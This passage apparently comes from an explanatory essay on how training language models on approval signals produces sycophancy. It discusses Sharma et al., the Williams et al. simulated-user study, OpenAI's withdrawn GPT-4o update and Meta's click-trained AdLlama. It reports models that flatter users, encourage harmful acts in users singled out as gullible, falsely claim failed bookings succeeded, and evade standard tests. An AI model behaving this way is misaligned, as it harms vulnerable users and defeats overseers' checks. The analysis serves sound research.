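But the two experiments started from different models, and RL used a different mixture of training prompts. Sharma and colleagues say that the effects depend on the details of the optimization method. During RL training of another model, with 52 billion parameters and a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy increased, while mimicry had no clear trend. So even two RL runs didn't increase the same forms of sycophancy.

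The starting model matters because optimization works on differences between its own responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats best-of-n and RLHF as two ways to optimize the same learned reward, and defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's prompt has signalled. For the ideal RL solution, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ), one can work out how sycophancy changes as the KL penalty λ gets weaker:

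d E[g] / d(1/λ) = Cov(g, r)

Here g is 1 for a sycophantic response and 0 for any other, r is the reward, and the covariance is taken over the responses the model currently writes to a prompt. Sycophancy increases if the model's sycophantic responses score higher on average than its other responses, and decreases if they score lower. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy in a model whose sycophantic responses are badly written and increase it in one whose sycophantic responses are well written.

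The covariance can also change sign during optimization. If sycophantic responses score worse on average but their scores vary more, mild selection reduces sycophancy and strong selection increases it, as in the earlier model of correct and incorrect answers. The Claude results are compatible with this, but the difference in starting models could explain them equally well.

Strong selection can also reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to agree with users' misconceptions, sampled 4,096 responses for each one, and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best. This selection, about 7.3 nats, reduced sycophancy overall, but the model started out almost entirely sycophantic, so it had plenty of room to improve.

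For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model still chose a sycophantic response about 75 percent of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have done so about 25 percent of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 responses was truthful. The reward model therefore chose a sycophantic response in roughly two-thirds of the cases where a truthful one was available.

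Human preferences can also favour either sycophancy or truthfulness. The researchers used 15,000 comparisons from the training data for Anthropic's models to estimate how features of a response affect its chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors, but people also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal. No single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Crowd-workers without internet access tended to prefer detailed corrections to convincing sycophantic answers, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions.

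Later work has not settled how much sycophancy comes from training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found sycophancy in models before any such training, but the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. The paper also summarizes a study that compared 11 models. In 48 percent of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took, and the study found that preference datasets reward this kind of social sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also saw sycophancy in Claude 2 before RL began, so RL was at most one of its causes.

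### Learning which users to mislead

A model usually has little information about the paid annotators who rate its answers, but users often reveal a good deal about themselves, and a model can learn to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model played the assistant, and other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

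The conversations covered four situations:

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
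| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model had been trained for safety and behaved well in most of the situations, although it was already sycophantic about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme with further training. This is one of the few results on approval that follow a single reward as optimization gets stronger, and it fits the strong-optimization claim. It also suggests that exploits can appear after little training when they are heavily rewarded.

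The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The results show that training can find such a vulnerability, but not how many real people have it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario with the undecided user is unrealistic, but argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of users would reward harmful replies.

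To test this, the researchers made only some of the therapy users exploitable. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and rated sensible advice highly. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the rest appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not call the exploitable users gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

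A small calculation shows why targeting pays. Suppose that a harmful reply raises an exploitable user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l, and that a share q of users is exploitable. Giving the harmful reply to everyone raises the average rating only if

q g > (1 − q) l

Suppose a harmful reply raises approval by g among the exploitable share q of users and lowers it by l among the rest. If q is 2 percent, giving everyone the harmful reply raises average approval only if g is more than 49 times l. But if the assistant can tell users apart and gives the harmful reply only to the exploitable ones, average approval rises by qg, however small q is. The increase averaged over all users is tiny, but the exploitable users may be badly harmed.

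This qualifies the earlier point that a large gain in average belief shift requires tricks in many letters. A chatbot might deceive only the few residents it could most easily mislead, which would barely change the campaign's average. Unlike a letter with the same text for every household, a conversation can be adapted to those residents.

Standard tests could also miss the problem. When 2 percent of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original's. These tests don't contain the personal cues that trigger the behaviour.

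Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some situations. For bookings, it stopped the assistant from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. As with the penalties on the Old Bailey prosecutors, behavior that the checker missed could still bring a reward.

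### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

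The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the sycophancy went away.

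Changing the mix of rewards can change a model's behaviour without any increase in optimization strength. Suppose a frank reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 2 points lower on user ratings. If the ratings are added to the main reward with a weight of 0.4, the frank reply wins by 0.2 points. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points, and the same number of training steps would push the model toward flattery instead of frankness. The update is therefore better evidence about which behaviour user approval favours than about the effects of stronger optimization.

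The checks before release show the difference between the two gaps. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. As a predictor of what users would like, the rating reward had apparently worked. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. More of the same user feedback might only have strengthened the case for release.

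OpenAI described how the replies changed but did not publish counts of flattering or harmful ones before and after the update. The change was noticeable enough for the company to reverse the release, but its size is unknown. Agreeing with users is also different from persuading them. A campaign would want to move people towards a position chosen in advance, and a model that reinforces their existing opinions may not do that.

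### Advertisements trained on clicks

Clicks measure belief less directly than ratings do, but companies can collect them in very large numbers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. Meta began with about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that were identical except for the main text. It trained a reward model to predict which ad in each pair had the higher click-through rate, or clicks per view. It then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write high-scoring text, with penalties for KL divergence and length. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write ads that were too long.

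The reward model picked the better ad in only about 57 percent of new pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. But the click data are noisy, so even a perfect reward model would appear to be wrong on some pairs. For an ad with a true click-through rate of 3 percent, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points after 2,000 views, the minimum for the training data. If another ad's true rate were 3.3 percent, the weaker ad would often get the higher measured rate by luck.

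To test AdLlama, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or one trained only to imitate selected ads. Over ten weeks in early 2024, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 percent higher click-through rate (about 3.3 percent versus 3.1 percent), or roughly two more clicks per thousand views. The 95 percent confidence interval for the relative increase, calculated from the paper's standard error, runs from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent.

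Part of the gain may have come from more selection rather than better writing. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use and could edit them. Those with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more ad variations but about the same number of ads. This gave Meta's delivery system, which favours the best-performing variations, more options for each ad. The trial therefore tested a combination of RL, human choice and something like best-of-n on real clicks.

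The trial measured clicks, views and the numbers of ads and variations, so its results don't show how the text of the ads changed. Both clearer product descriptions and exaggerated offers could raise the click-through rate.

Jiang and colleagues describe only one change in content, which happened during development. PPO kept raising the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers attributed this to overoptimization and used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the model. This is the familiar overoptimization curve in a commercial setting, although the researchers judged the decline in quality subjectively and did not quantify it.

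Such checks can catch repetitive ads, but they are less suited to catching a false claim that gets real clicks. The second reward model also learned from clicks, and a human judge may be unable to tell that a "limited offer" isn't limited.

This would be fairly easy to check because AdLlama rewrites text that an advertiser has supplied. An auditor could list the claims in the original and count any new ones in each variation, much as Wei and colleagues compared prosecutors' arguments with the evidence list. Repeating the count on versions of the model from successive stages of PPO training would show whether added claims became more common before the text turned repetitive. Purchases, refunds and complaints could help show whether the people who clicked had been informed or misled.
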